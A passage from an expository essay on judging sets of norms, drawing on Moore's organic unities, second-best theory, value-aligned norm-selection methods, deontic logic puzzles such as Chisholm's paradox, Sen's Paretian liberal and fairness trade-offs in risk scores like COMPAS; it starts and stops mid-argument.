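A defence lawyer in a criminal case has the good reply that if she held back whenever she believed a witness, she could misjudge one and her client could go to prison. The reply is weaker when a lawyer represents a company in a dispute over an invoice, because the company stands to lose only money. The scores show how a norm that is bad alone may belong in a good set, but not that following it wrongs nobody.

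### Moore's organic unities

The British philosopher G. E. Moore described this kind of pattern in general terms in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. His best-known example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value, but appreciating something beautiful is very valuable. Moore thought punishment might work similarly. Wrongdoing and pain are both bad, yet wrongdoing with punishment may be less bad than wrongdoing without it.

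Moore distinguished the value of something "as a whole" from its value "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts. If we treat the scores in the complaints example as intrinsic values and the empty set as worth 0, the value as a whole is the interaction, −6, and the value on the whole is −6 + 2 + 3 = −1.

Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value things have for their own sake, whereas the complaint rules interact because people with grudges take advantage of them. We can accept that interaction without accepting organic unities. Equality is a better candidate for an organic unity, since no patient's waiting time is unequal by itself. If two patients each wait an hour, their total wait is the same as if one waited two hours and the other didn't wait. Someone may still think the first arrangement fairer, even if the difference has no further effects.

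On Moore's view, a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, and the whole contributes something extra. Someone who shares Dancy's view, that a feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another, could say instead that rule *b* becomes bad when combined with rule *a*. The total is −1 on either account, so it can't be used to choose between them. In practice, a clinic that accepts Moore's account can keep a list of values for its separate norms and correct the total for interactions, while on Dancy's there may be no fixed values to list.

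### Second best

Economists reached a related conclusion by asking what to do when an ideal is out of reach. Welfare economists had a list of conditions for an efficient economy, one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. One condition is that the price of a good equals the cost of producing one more unit. In their general theory of the second best, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one of these conditions can't be met, it is generally not best to meet all the others.

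A monopolist whose factory pollutes a river keeps prices high by producing less, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about pollution, competing firms will produce more and the river will get dirtier. The economy will be closer to the ideal in one respect, but people may be worse off.

A small model shows the connection with interaction. Let $x$ be the hours of the clinic's telephone line and $y$ the hours of its walk-in service, both measured so that 1 is the ideal amount. Let the value of a timetable be

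$$V(x,y) = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2 - (x-1)(y-1).$$

The best timetable is $x = y = 1$, with a value of 0. Now suppose the clinic can't afford a telephone line, so $x = 0$. The value becomes

$$V(0,y) = -1 - (y-1)^2 + (y-1),$$

which is highest at $y = 1.5$. If the clinic keeps its walk-in hours at the original ideal, the value is −1. If it extends them by half, the value rises to −0.75. The product term is responsible for the change, because each service can partly stand in for the other. Without that term, the best choice of $y$ would stay at 1 whatever happened to the telephone line.

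*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* says that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, nobody can be sure that removing one violation will help, and adding another could even be an improvement. But the version in the *Cato Journal* is scathing about the theory. It allows that the theory might be useful for blackboard demonstrations but says it can't advance the analysis of public issues, which calls for plausible reasoning rather than proofs.

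That complaint is fair if someone expects the theorem to show which reform to make, because it doesn't. But it does rule out the common argument that we should adopt a norm now because an ideal set would contain it. A reformer can still have good evidence that the norm would help, provided the evidence concerns the existing set. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem applies to choices between abstract normative principles as well as to the policies that put them into practice. If so, a society that can't fully respect one principle of justice shouldn't assume that it ought to follow the rest exactly as it would in an ideal world.

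### When separate scores are safe

Scoring norms separately gives the right total for every set when each norm $n$ has a fixed worth $w(n)$, so that

$$V(N) = V(\text{none}) + \sum_{n \in N} w(n).$$

There are then no interactions of any size. A norm has the same worth alone, when added to any set, and on average, so all three readings give the same result. This is most plausible for norms that affect different people and use different resources. Rules about washing hands and about large print in letters probably come close. Any two rules that take up staff time can affect each other. Even when the worths add exactly, we still have to compare the total with any limit on totals, as the three benefits showed.

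Two weaker conditions also help. The first is that every norm adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The sum of the separate worths then can't exceed the set's worth, so if the sum passes, the set does too. The second is a limit on how much harm interactions can do. Suppose four norms have separate worths that total 12, the pass mark is 5, and interactions can't lower the total by more than 6. The set will score at least 6 and pass. Under either condition, the inspector needs information about combinations that isn't in the separate scores.

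### Adding up the values that norms support

Some methods for choosing norms score a set by adding up the scores of its norms. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* starts with a society's ranking of its values. The lowest value counts 1, and each higher value counts 1 more than the sum of all those below it, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the sum for the values it supports. The paper proves that adding a norm always raises the set's score. Judged by score alone, no norm can make a set worse, so any conflict has to come from the separate constraints, which list pairs of norms that exclude each other, replace each other or overlap.

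The paper's airport example shows how much depends on that list. One norm lets all passengers cross the border without doing anything further. Others require passport registration or a form, with separate form norms for everyone, for locals and for visitors. Free movement counts 2 and safety counts 1. The software finds two best sets, each scoring 3. Both include free crossing for everyone, but one adds a form for locals and the other a form for visitors. A local who has to fill in a form can't also cross without doing anything. In the list, free crossing excludes a form for everyone, but the narrower versions are missing. This omission can't be detected from the score, because each form rule adds 1 to any set.

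Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, use a similar border example with a longer list of norms, where allowing free crossing excludes every other norm. They also object to turning ranked values into numbers, because a value that many norms support may then outweigh a more important one that few norms support. With the airport's numbers, three safety norms would total 3 and outweigh one norm for free movement, which would count for 2.

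Their alternative uses only rankings. In their example, norm 1 supports the more important of two values, and norms 2 and 3 support the other. Every set that contains norm 1 ranks above every set that doesn't, and among the sets that contain it, larger sets rank higher. Norms 1 and 2 can't be adopted together, so the method selects norms 1 and 3. Preferring larger sets makes sense only because Serramia and colleagues assume that every candidate norm is beneficial. On this assumption, the clinic's two complaint rules would both be candidates, and the method would select both unless somebody already knew that they shouldn't be combined.

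This kind of method suits a first sorting of a long list. According to the 2017 paper, Madrid's participation portal held more than two thousand proposals. Standard software can search for a set that avoids the recorded conflicts, but the method can't discover a harmful combination that nobody has recorded.

### Scoring simulated outcomes

The other approach is to run the norms in a model and score the outcomes. Montes and Sierra criticise the additive methods for taking the link between each norm and its values as given. They want to determine this link from outcomes, building on an earlier measure by Sierra and colleagues.

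That measure averages how much better or worse a simulated world becomes at each step, judged by a chosen value. Sierra and colleagues tried it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. They compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. Each simulation sampled 20,000 runs of ten rounds.

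Which tax ranked first depended on the definition of equality. When equality was defined by the proportional gap between the players, the rising tax came first whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The flat tax tied with no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the proportional gap unchanged. Under another definition, which counted only an agent's own gain, an agent who always cooperated did best with no tax. The rising tax also leaves two cooperating players with 3 each instead of 6, the same as they would get if both defected. The proportional measure doesn't reflect that loss, because the players' payoffs are equal in either case.

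In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restate the measure for Markov decision processes, which are standard models of step-by-step decisions, and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it empirically. In their example, a driverless car that always drives slowly scores 0 for safety, and one that drives fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. The slow car scores 0 even though its rule prevents accidents, because the measure averages changes in safety and a journey that stays safe throughout has none.

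Montes and Sierra avoid that problem by scoring the final state of a simulation. Their model has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the model ranks them by wealth, divides them into five equal groups and applies four norms. The first sets the share of wealth that each group pays into a common fund, which grows by 5 percent. The second shares the fund out among the groups. Of the agents, 190 always pay and 10 are evaders who always try not to, so the third norm sets the chance of catching an evader and the fourth sets the fine.

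The equality score is $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. The fairness score is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the proportion of evaders who finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, and make the result negative if both are negative. They average each score over 500 simulated paths of ten steps. They then search for the tax rates, shares, chance of detection and fine that score highest, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes the best candidates found so far.

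| What the norms aim at | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving everything unchanged | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both, multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms for equality almost eliminate inequality but score −0.28 on fairness, and in the paper's sample run most evaders finish among the richest. Montes and Sierra offer the last row as the compromise under which the two values are most compatible. It has a higher fine and a higher chance of detection than the set that aims at the product of the two values, but a lower fairness score. Judging these sets by how harsh their rules on evaders look would therefore rank them wrongly on fairness. Choosing between them is also a moral decision, because the compromise scores 0.03 higher on equality but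 0.14 lower on fairness, and the search can't settle whether that is a good exchange.

The Shapley values divide the improvement over the unchanged society among the four norms:

| Norm | In the equality set | In the fairness set | In the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting taxes | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Sharing out the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
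| Fining evaders | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the total improvement. The first two do, at 0.61 and 1.52. The third adds up to 0.83, but another table in the same paper gives an improvement of 0.88 (from −0.22 to 0.66). Rounding could explain only about half of the gap. The search may have chosen a norm set that scored high by chance in its sampled runs. A score of 0.61 instead of 0.66 would make the column add up, and multiplying that set's separate scores gives a result close to that, 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. Whatever the cause, an uncertainty of 0.05 is a good reason not to rely on the 0.00 for collecting taxes.

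Montes and Sierra also tested whether the three sets they had tuned first were monotone, meaning that putting a norm back never lowers the score. Only the equality set was. In the fairness set, all four Shapley values are positive, so every norm helps on average, but at least one lowers the score in some combination. Tax collection is a likely example. If nobody catches evaders, only the honest agents pay, while the evaders still receive their share of the fund and move up the ranking. Without taxes, catching people and fining them have an effect only in combination. Because the best set may not be monotone, Montes and Sierra advise against tuning one norm at a time.

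### What the tax scores assume

In this model, "fairness" measures only whether evaders end up poorest, not whether their punishment is proportionate or how anyone else fares. The norms tuned for fairness take only 1 percent from the poorest group and give it only 2 percent of the fund, which makes it hard for evaders there to become richer. But the group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest people face the same difficulty. Most of us would call that unfair, yet these norms score 0.93 for fairness. No innocent person is ever caught in the model, so a right to appeal against fines would also have no value there.

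Multiplying scores also makes the result depend on where zero is set, a choice that has no moral basis in the model. A fairness score of −0.28 means that 36 percent of evaders finish in the poorest group. Chance would put 20 percent there, so even the norms tuned for equality put more evaders there than chance would, although many others finish rich. If Montes and Sierra had set zero at the chance level, this set's fairness score would have been positive, and so would its combined score.

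The baseline raises a similar difficulty. Calculating a Shapley value requires a baseline, which defines what it means for a norm to be absent. Montes and Sierra choose theirs by hand: no taxes, no detection, no fines and an equal fifth of the fund for each group. They require a good baseline to leave the society as it was. But when nobody pays in, the fund is empty and how it is shared makes no difference, so a rule that gives everything to the richest group would also meet the requirement.

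With equal shares as the baseline, collecting taxes gets 0.50 of the credit for equality and sharing out the fund gets 0.03, because the fund is shared equally even without a sharing norm. If the fund went entirely to the rich without that norm, collecting taxes alone would increase inequality, and the sharing norm would get much more of the credit, even though the actual norm set and its results would be the same.

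The calculation also has the problem of second best. It removes the fine but keeps the tax rates and shares that the search chose to go with it. A government that gave up fines would presumably adjust the other norms, so the drop in the score overstates the loss. The settings may not be the best available either, since the search could stop once it found a set scoring above 0.9. And because the agents never respond to the norms, even to a tax of 72 percent of their wealth at every step, we can't treat these figures as predictions about real taxpayers.

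Even a Shapley value without these problems would measure only how much a norm contributes to a score. Suppose the society added a norm that allowed anyone to take an evader's belongings. This norm could push more evaders into the poorest group and so get a positive value for fairness in the model, but that would not make theft from evaders permissible. A norm that protected evaders from theft might get a negative value for the same reason, but we would still have good grounds to keep it.

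## When can all the norms in a set be obeyed?

Judging norms by their results makes sense only if people can follow the norms. Logicians call a set of statements consistent if all of them could be true at once. But a norm such as "Keep patients' confidences" is neither true nor false, so this test doesn't apply directly to norms.

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out in the 1930s that this makes all reasoning about norms puzzling. As he stated the problem (quoted in Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*), only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions, yet people evidently infer commands from other commands. If the rule is "Warn anyone a patient seriously threatens", and a patient has threatened Mr Lee, the doctor concludes "Warn Mr Lee". That looks like good reasoning, although neither the rule nor the conclusion is true or false. Philosophers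 call this Jørgensen's dilemma.

The usual solution is to look at statements that describe obedience, such as "The doctor warns Mr Lee" and "The doctor tells nobody what the patient said", which are true or false. Norms are then consistent if the statements that describe obeying them can all be true together. In *Deontic Logic*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, G. H. von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic, counts a set of commands as consistent if, under any conditions, it is logically possible to obey all the commands that apply. If the set also contains permissions, people must be able to use each permission while obeying all the commands. A permission to leave at five doesn't conflict with a permission to stay, but it does conflict with a duty to be at the desk until six.

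Von Wright also separates a norm from the statement that the norm exists. If a handbook both requires and forbids the same disclosure, it is true that it requires the disclosure and true that it forbids it, so checking only those two statements wouldn't reveal the conflict. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* answers Jørgensen differently, arguing that issuing a norm in appropriate circumstances makes its content true, so ordinary logic applies. Neither account changes the situation of a doctor who can't comply with two norms together.

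Von Wright was troubled less by technicalities than by whether conflicting orders contradict each other. If one person orders you to open a window and another forbids it, both orders exist, so the contradiction isn't obvious. He calls this a conflict of wills. If the same person gives both orders, he thinks we would struggle to understand what that person was trying to do. The clinic can leave this question open. Suppose a state law requires the doctor to warn people and her professional body forbids her to disclose anything. She is subject to both norms and can't obey both, even though they come from different authorities.

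### Marcus's test and a stronger one

In 1980 the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a much weaker test. By her definition, rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, applies this to defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' disclosures confidential but must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. These duties often conflict, yet they pass the test because there is a possible world in which clients never commit perjury. McConnell adds that this doesn't help a lawyer who faces the conflict in our world.

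The clinic's norms pass in the same way, because a set fails only if every possible world contains a conflict. In some possible world, no patient threatens anyone and patients happen to arrive in order of urgency. Staff there can keep every confidence without ever failing to warn, and the two queueing norms don't conflict. Even directly contradictory norms would pass. If the clinic added a norm never to warn anyone a patient threatens, nobody in that world would break either this norm or the one that requires warnings.

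Marcus wasn't trying to check handbooks. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, she argued that moral dilemmas are real but don't result from inconsistent principles, and her definition supports that conclusion. A clinic needs to know about situations that its own staff could face. Call a situation reachable if it could come about from how things now stand. The stronger test is that no reachable situation produces a conflict. Let $R$ be the set of reachable situations, and let $C_s(n)$ be the courses of action open to the staff in situation $s$ that comply with norm $n$, which means all of them if $n$ doesn't apply. The norm set $N$ passes if

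$$\bigcap_{n \in N} C_s(n) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } s \in R.$$

This means the staff can always do at least one thing that complies with every norm. Unlike this test, von Wright's covers conditions that nobody will ever face and counts norms as conflicting only when it is logically impossible to obey them all. It would therefore miss the conflict when a doctor is too far away to reach two patients in time.

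Suppose a patient tells the doctor in confidence that he means to hurt his neighbour. The doctor can stay silent, warn the neighbour without naming anyone, or warn her and name the patient.

| Situation | Keeps the confidence | Complies with the duty to warn | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient makes no threat | Silence | Anything, since the duty doesn't apply | Silence |
| He makes a threat, and the neighbour couldn't guess who made it | Silence or an unnamed warning | Either warning | An unnamed warning |
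| He makes a threat, and any warning would identify him | Silence | Either warning | Nothing |

The first row is enough for the norms to pass Marcus's test, because a world could consist entirely of such situations. The second shows that the norms can be compatible even after a threat, which isn't obvious from their wording. In the third they conflict, which could easily happen, for instance if the neighbour has only one enemy, so the clinic's norms fail the stronger test. An inspector who hadn't thought of the third row would have passed them, and inspectors can't get the list of rows from logic.

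The courses of action also have to cover what everyone does together. McConnell imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll when the only shop that sells it has one left. Either parent can keep the promise, but they can't both do so. He argues that such conflicts are less serious for a moral theory than conflicts between one person's duties, partly because no single person can choose what both parents do. They still matter for a clinic, because if two nurses must each give their own patient the last bed, the staff can't obey the whole set of norms, even though neither nurse faces a dilemma.

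Difficulties can also arise over time. Von Wright describes a pair of orders to open a window whenever it is closed and to close it whenever it is open. The orders never conflict, but obeying one always brings the other into force, so the work never ends. He calls these "Sisyphos-orders" and thinks they may be cruel but are not nonsensical. A person can also obey every norm for a while and then have no permitted action left. In C. L. Hamblin's model, which Payette describes, a norm is a set of forbidden steps in a branching tree of possible actions. A doctor who promises secrecy on Monday, as the norms allow, may find on Friday that they forbid every step open to her.

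### From a dilemma to a contradiction

The third row of the table leads to a contradiction if we accept two common principles about obligation. Write $OA$ for "the doctor ought to do $A$" and $\Diamond A$ for "she can do $A$". Let $A$ be keeping the confidence and $B$ warning the neighbour. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out essentially this argument:

1. $OA$. She ought to keep the confidence.
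2. $OB$. She ought to warn the neighbour.
3. $\neg\Diamond(A \land B)$. She can't do both.
4. $(OA \land OB) \rightarrow O(A \land B)$. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both.
5. $O(A \land B)$, from 1, 2 and 4.
6. $O(A \land B) \rightarrow \Diamond(A \land B)$. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
7. $\Diamond(A \land B)$, from 5 and 6, which contradicts 3.

Line 4 is an instance of the agglomeration principle, and line 6 is an instance of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Without them there is no contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, even $OA$ and $O\neg A$ aren't formally contradictory, because the contradictory of $OA$ is $\neg OA$.

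Philosophers who believe in dilemmas have usually given up one of the two principles. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can", so they could accept that the doctor ought to do both and can't. Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration, which leaves the doctor with a duty to do each but no duty to do both. Opponents of dilemmas keep the principles and deny that lines 1 to 3 can all be true, at least when "ought" means what she ought to do all things considered. Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, keeps both the dilemmas and the principles but changes the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, so reasoning can continue despite it.

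Giving up agglomeration or "ought implies can" doesn't remove every contradiction, because the encyclopedia gives another argument that uses neither. The doctor ought to keep the confidence ($OA$) and ought to warn the neighbour ($OB$), but can't do both, so warning the neighbour means not keeping the confidence. If whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory, then $O\neg A$ follows from $OB$. But if no act can be both obligatory and forbidden ($OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$), then $\neg O\neg A$ follows from $OA$, which is a contradiction. The encyclopedia describes these two principles as harder to reject than the first pair and calls it odd that most of the debate has been about the first argument. Defenders of dilemmas have most often rejected the principle about what an obligatory act brings with it.

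Those who argue that there are moral dilemmas also appeal to how people feel afterwards. A doctor who warns the neighbour may feel guilty about betraying her patient, and if she had stayed silent she would have felt guilty about the neighbour. If such guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she does wrong either way. McConnell replies that her feeling may be regret, which is appropriate whenever something good is lost, even if she did the right thing. Insisting that she should feel guilt assumes that she did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. He adds that one duty may come first even if we don't know which. These replies weaken the case for dilemmas but don't show that there are none.

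A clinic has good reason to repair the norms in the third row whichever side is right. Even if morality contains dilemmas that nobody can remove, the clinic wrote its own norms and can amend them. Staff also can't work out what to do from norms that require incompatible acts, and guiding staff is one of the main reasons for having norms. But the conflict doesn't show that either norm is wrong. It may be caused by a shortage of beds or, as Chopra and Singh say of Jean Valjean, by the society around the person. The person may also have caused it. McConnell sets aside cases in which someone knowingly makes two incompatible promises, because that person got into the dilemma by doing something wrong.

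### Priorities and exceptions

The simplest fix is to rank the norms. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says we shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, so protecting people comes before repaying debts. The clinic could likewise rank giving warnings above keeping confidences. But a fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong, as it would be for Ross's duties.

Ranking norms also doesn't help when a norm conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and says both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, and a duty can't outrank itself. In the clinic, two patients might threaten different people on the same night, leaving the doctor time to warn only one of those people. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist say the real duty in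 such cases is to save one or the other. The clinic could change its norm to require staff to warn as many people as they can, but it would then no longer be promising to warn everyone in danger.

The other repair is to write an exception, such as "Keep patients' confidences unless a patient seriously threatens someone and no warning could protect that person without identifying the patient". This fixes the third row without changing the second. It may change what the doctor owes the patient. Under a ranking, the confidentiality norm still applies when she warns the neighbour, so it makes sense for her to explain herself to the patient or apologise. Under an exception, the norm doesn't apply, so she hasn't broken it. If the clinic thinks the patient deserves an explanation anyway, it needs another norm to require one. Once patients know about the exception, some may stop confiding, and the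 doctor would then hear of fewer threats.

Writing exceptions also takes work. Four norms form 6 pairs to check for conflicts, and 20 norms form 190, not counting larger combinations. Software can help find the conflicts, but somebody still has to decide what each exception should be. Van Fraassen (1972) holds in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation* that even "Thou shalt not kill" normally has exceptions, because statements of obligation carry a tacit "other things being equal". If so, particularists have reason to doubt that anyone can list all the exceptions.

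A set of norms could also avoid conflict by requiring less. McConnell observes that a theory that demanded only silence and celibacy might avoid conflicts between people, but would leave out most of what we think people owe each other. The clinic could remove its conflict by dropping the duty to warn, but the neighbour would be worse off. Some attractive principles cannot be reconciled however they are worded.

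### Norms for after a breach

Some norms apply only when somebody has broken another one. If a nurse leaks a patient's record, she ought to tell the patient. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that duties of this kind are surprisingly hard to express in standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his example, with $g$ for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and $t$ for "he tells them he is coming":

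1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours: $Og$.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(g \rightarrow t)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$.
4. He doesn't go: $\neg g$.

Nothing here seems contradictory. But in the standard system the first two sentences imply $Ot$ and the last two imply $O\neg t$, so Jones both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours. Putting the second and third sentences into the same form doesn't help, because one of them then follows from another sentence, even though each clearly adds something. If the second becomes $g \rightarrow Ot$, it follows from the fourth, because logicians count "if $g$, then anything" as true whenever $g$ is false. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$, it follows from the first.

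Many logicians therefore use a separate notion of conditional obligation, $O(t \mid g)$, meaning that $t$ ought to be the case given $g$. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, distinguish two ways to derive an ordinary obligation from it. One infers $Ot$ from $O(t \mid g)$ and what Jones ought to do, $Og$, while the other infers $Ot$ from $O(t \mid g)$ and what he actually does, $g$. No consistent extension of the standard system can contain both inferences.

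Their own solution adds time. Early in the day Jones ought to go, and so he ought to tell his neighbours. Once it is too late for him to go, he ought not to tell them. The two duties don't conflict because he has them at different times. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) draws the lesson that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from our circumstances, not on a perfect world. Van Fraassen gives a similar account, in which a person ought to do $A$ given $C$ if, among the outcomes where $C$ holds, some outcome with $A$ is better than every outcome without it. A further fact can then cancel the duty. In one of his examples, we should answer questions truthfully, but not when a truthful answer would help a crime succeed.

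Checking only situations in which everyone complies can therefore miss conflicts between norms. Suppose the clinic requires staff to tell a patient about a leak immediately, and also forbids them to discuss any leak until a manager has investigated. Neither norm applies if everyone keeps confidences. But after one leak, staff cannot obey both, so the reachable situations must include those that staff reach by breaking a norm.

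### Gaps and repetitions

In *Normative Systems* (1971), Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine philosophers of law, wanted a set of norms to be complete and independent as well as consistent. To test completeness, one lists the possible cases and the possible solutions, such as requiring, forbidding or permitting an act. In Rodríguez's simplified version of their definition, a case is a gap if the norms don't connect it with any of the solutions. The clinic has a gap when two equally urgent patients arrive together, because neither queueing norm determines whom to see first.

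A rule that permits everything not otherwise forbidden would fill most gaps at once, but not necessarily well. In Chopra and Singh's example, it would have permitted the carmaker to listen to its passengers, which was the original problem.

Independence means that no norm repeats what the others already settle. A norm that staff treat heart attacks before sprains adds little to "Treat the most urgent first". The extra norm may help new staff, but it can cause problems if the clinic amends one norm and forgets the other. Logicians also discuss whether a set of norms is coherent, but they haven't agreed on what coherence is. Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre listed this as an open problem in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (2007), and Pigozzi and van der Torre included it in a later list of challenges.

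None of these properties makes norms good. Imagine a clinic with two norms: turn away every patient who can't pay, and sell the records of every patient who can. Staff can obey both in every reachable situation, each patient falls under exactly one of them, and neither repeats the other. If a new manager adds a norm that staff keep patients' information confidential, the set becomes inconsistent. Deleting either the new norm or the one about selling records would make the set consistent again, and the consistency test gives no reason to prefer one deletion to the other.

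## Are some attractive principles impossible to combine?

A clinic can fix an inconsistent handbook by rewriting its norms, but that doesn't help when the principles people use to judge norms conflict. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems about such principles. Each theorem takes a few conditions that look acceptable individually and shows that nothing can meet them all. Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up a condition, and critics often disagree about which.

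### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked how a society could rank possible outcomes on the basis of what its members prefer. He set three conditions:

- The method works whatever people happen to prefer.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have a minimal personal right, meaning that there is at least one pair of outcomes that society must rank as that person does.

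In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that either could read. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

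If only Prude's reading is at stake, Prude should decide, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". If only Lewd's reading is at stake, Lewd should decide, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. The result is a circle:

$$\text{Prude} \succ \text{Lewd} \succ \text{nobody} \succ \text{Prude}.$$

Whichever outcome society chooses, one of its own principles ranks another above it.

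The same thing can happen with any two rights. Suppose Ann's preference settles the ranking of $w$ and $x$, and Ben's settles the ranking of $y$ and $z$. The method has to work for all preferences, including those where Ann's order is $z, w, x, y$ and Ben's is $x, y, z, w$. Ann's right then puts $w$ above $x$, and Ben's puts $y$ above $z$. Both prefer $x$ to $y$ and $z$ to $w$. So $w$ ranks above $x$, $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$, and $z$ above $w$.

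Economists argued about this for decades. One proposal is to drop the first condition, since the circle arises only when people care strongly about what others read. If people care only about their own reading, rights and unanimity may never conflict. But rights would then be least secure among intolerant neighbours, where people most need them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom also faces Sen's paradox and can't easily escape it by restricting people's preferences.

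Others would change the information that society uses. Ng's *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) argues that paradoxes of social choice can be solved by taking account of how strongly people prefer things. That would break the circle, but a neighbour who was disgusted enough could then override Lewd's choice of what to read, so it would be hard to say that Lewd had a right to choose.

*Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, more bluntly calls Sen's argument really bad, because a liberal has nothing to object to if the two men freely agree that Prude will read the book. This seems right, since people can often waive their rights. But once Prude has Lewd's promise not to read the book, he would rather put it away unread, so someone would have to watch him to make sure he reads it.

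The most useful reply for people who write norms is to apply the Pareto principle to codes of rights instead of single outcomes. Prude and Lewd might both prefer a code that lets people choose their own reading to one that lets neighbours choose for them, even though each would like an exception for this book. Similarly, a clinic could let patients decide who sees their records without reopening the matter whenever two patients would both prefer another result. However, such a code will sometimes leave people with an outcome that they all like less than another.

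### Risk scores that treat groups fairly

Suppose the clinic buys software that flags patients it predicts won't pay a bill, and the clinic asks those patients for a deposit. The clinic wants three measures to be equal between two groups of patients. The first is precision, the share of flagged patients who wouldn't have paid. The second is the miss rate, the share of non-payers whom the software fails to flag. The third is the false positive rate, the share of payers whom it flags.

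Take a group of $N$ patients in which a share $p$, the base rate, won't pay. With a miss rate of $m$, the software correctly flags $pN(1-m)$ of them. If its precision is $r$, there are $(1-r)/r$ wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ patients who would have paid gives the false positive rate:

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot(1-m).$$

If $r$ and $m$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, $f$ generally has to differ too. With a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4, the figures for two groups of 600 are:

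| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Won't pay (base rate) | 300 (50%) | 150 (25%) |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Would have paid | 300 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

An honest payer in group A is three times as likely to be asked for a deposit as one in group B. If the deposit is $50, honest payers are asked for an average of $20 in group A and $6.67 in group B. The clinic could lower group A's false positive rate to 13.3% without changing the precision, but only by letting the software miss 80% of the non-payers in that group.

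*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

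Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They require calibration in each group, so that among patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% don't pay. They also require payers to have the same average score, $x$, in both groups, and non-payers to have the same average score, $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate:

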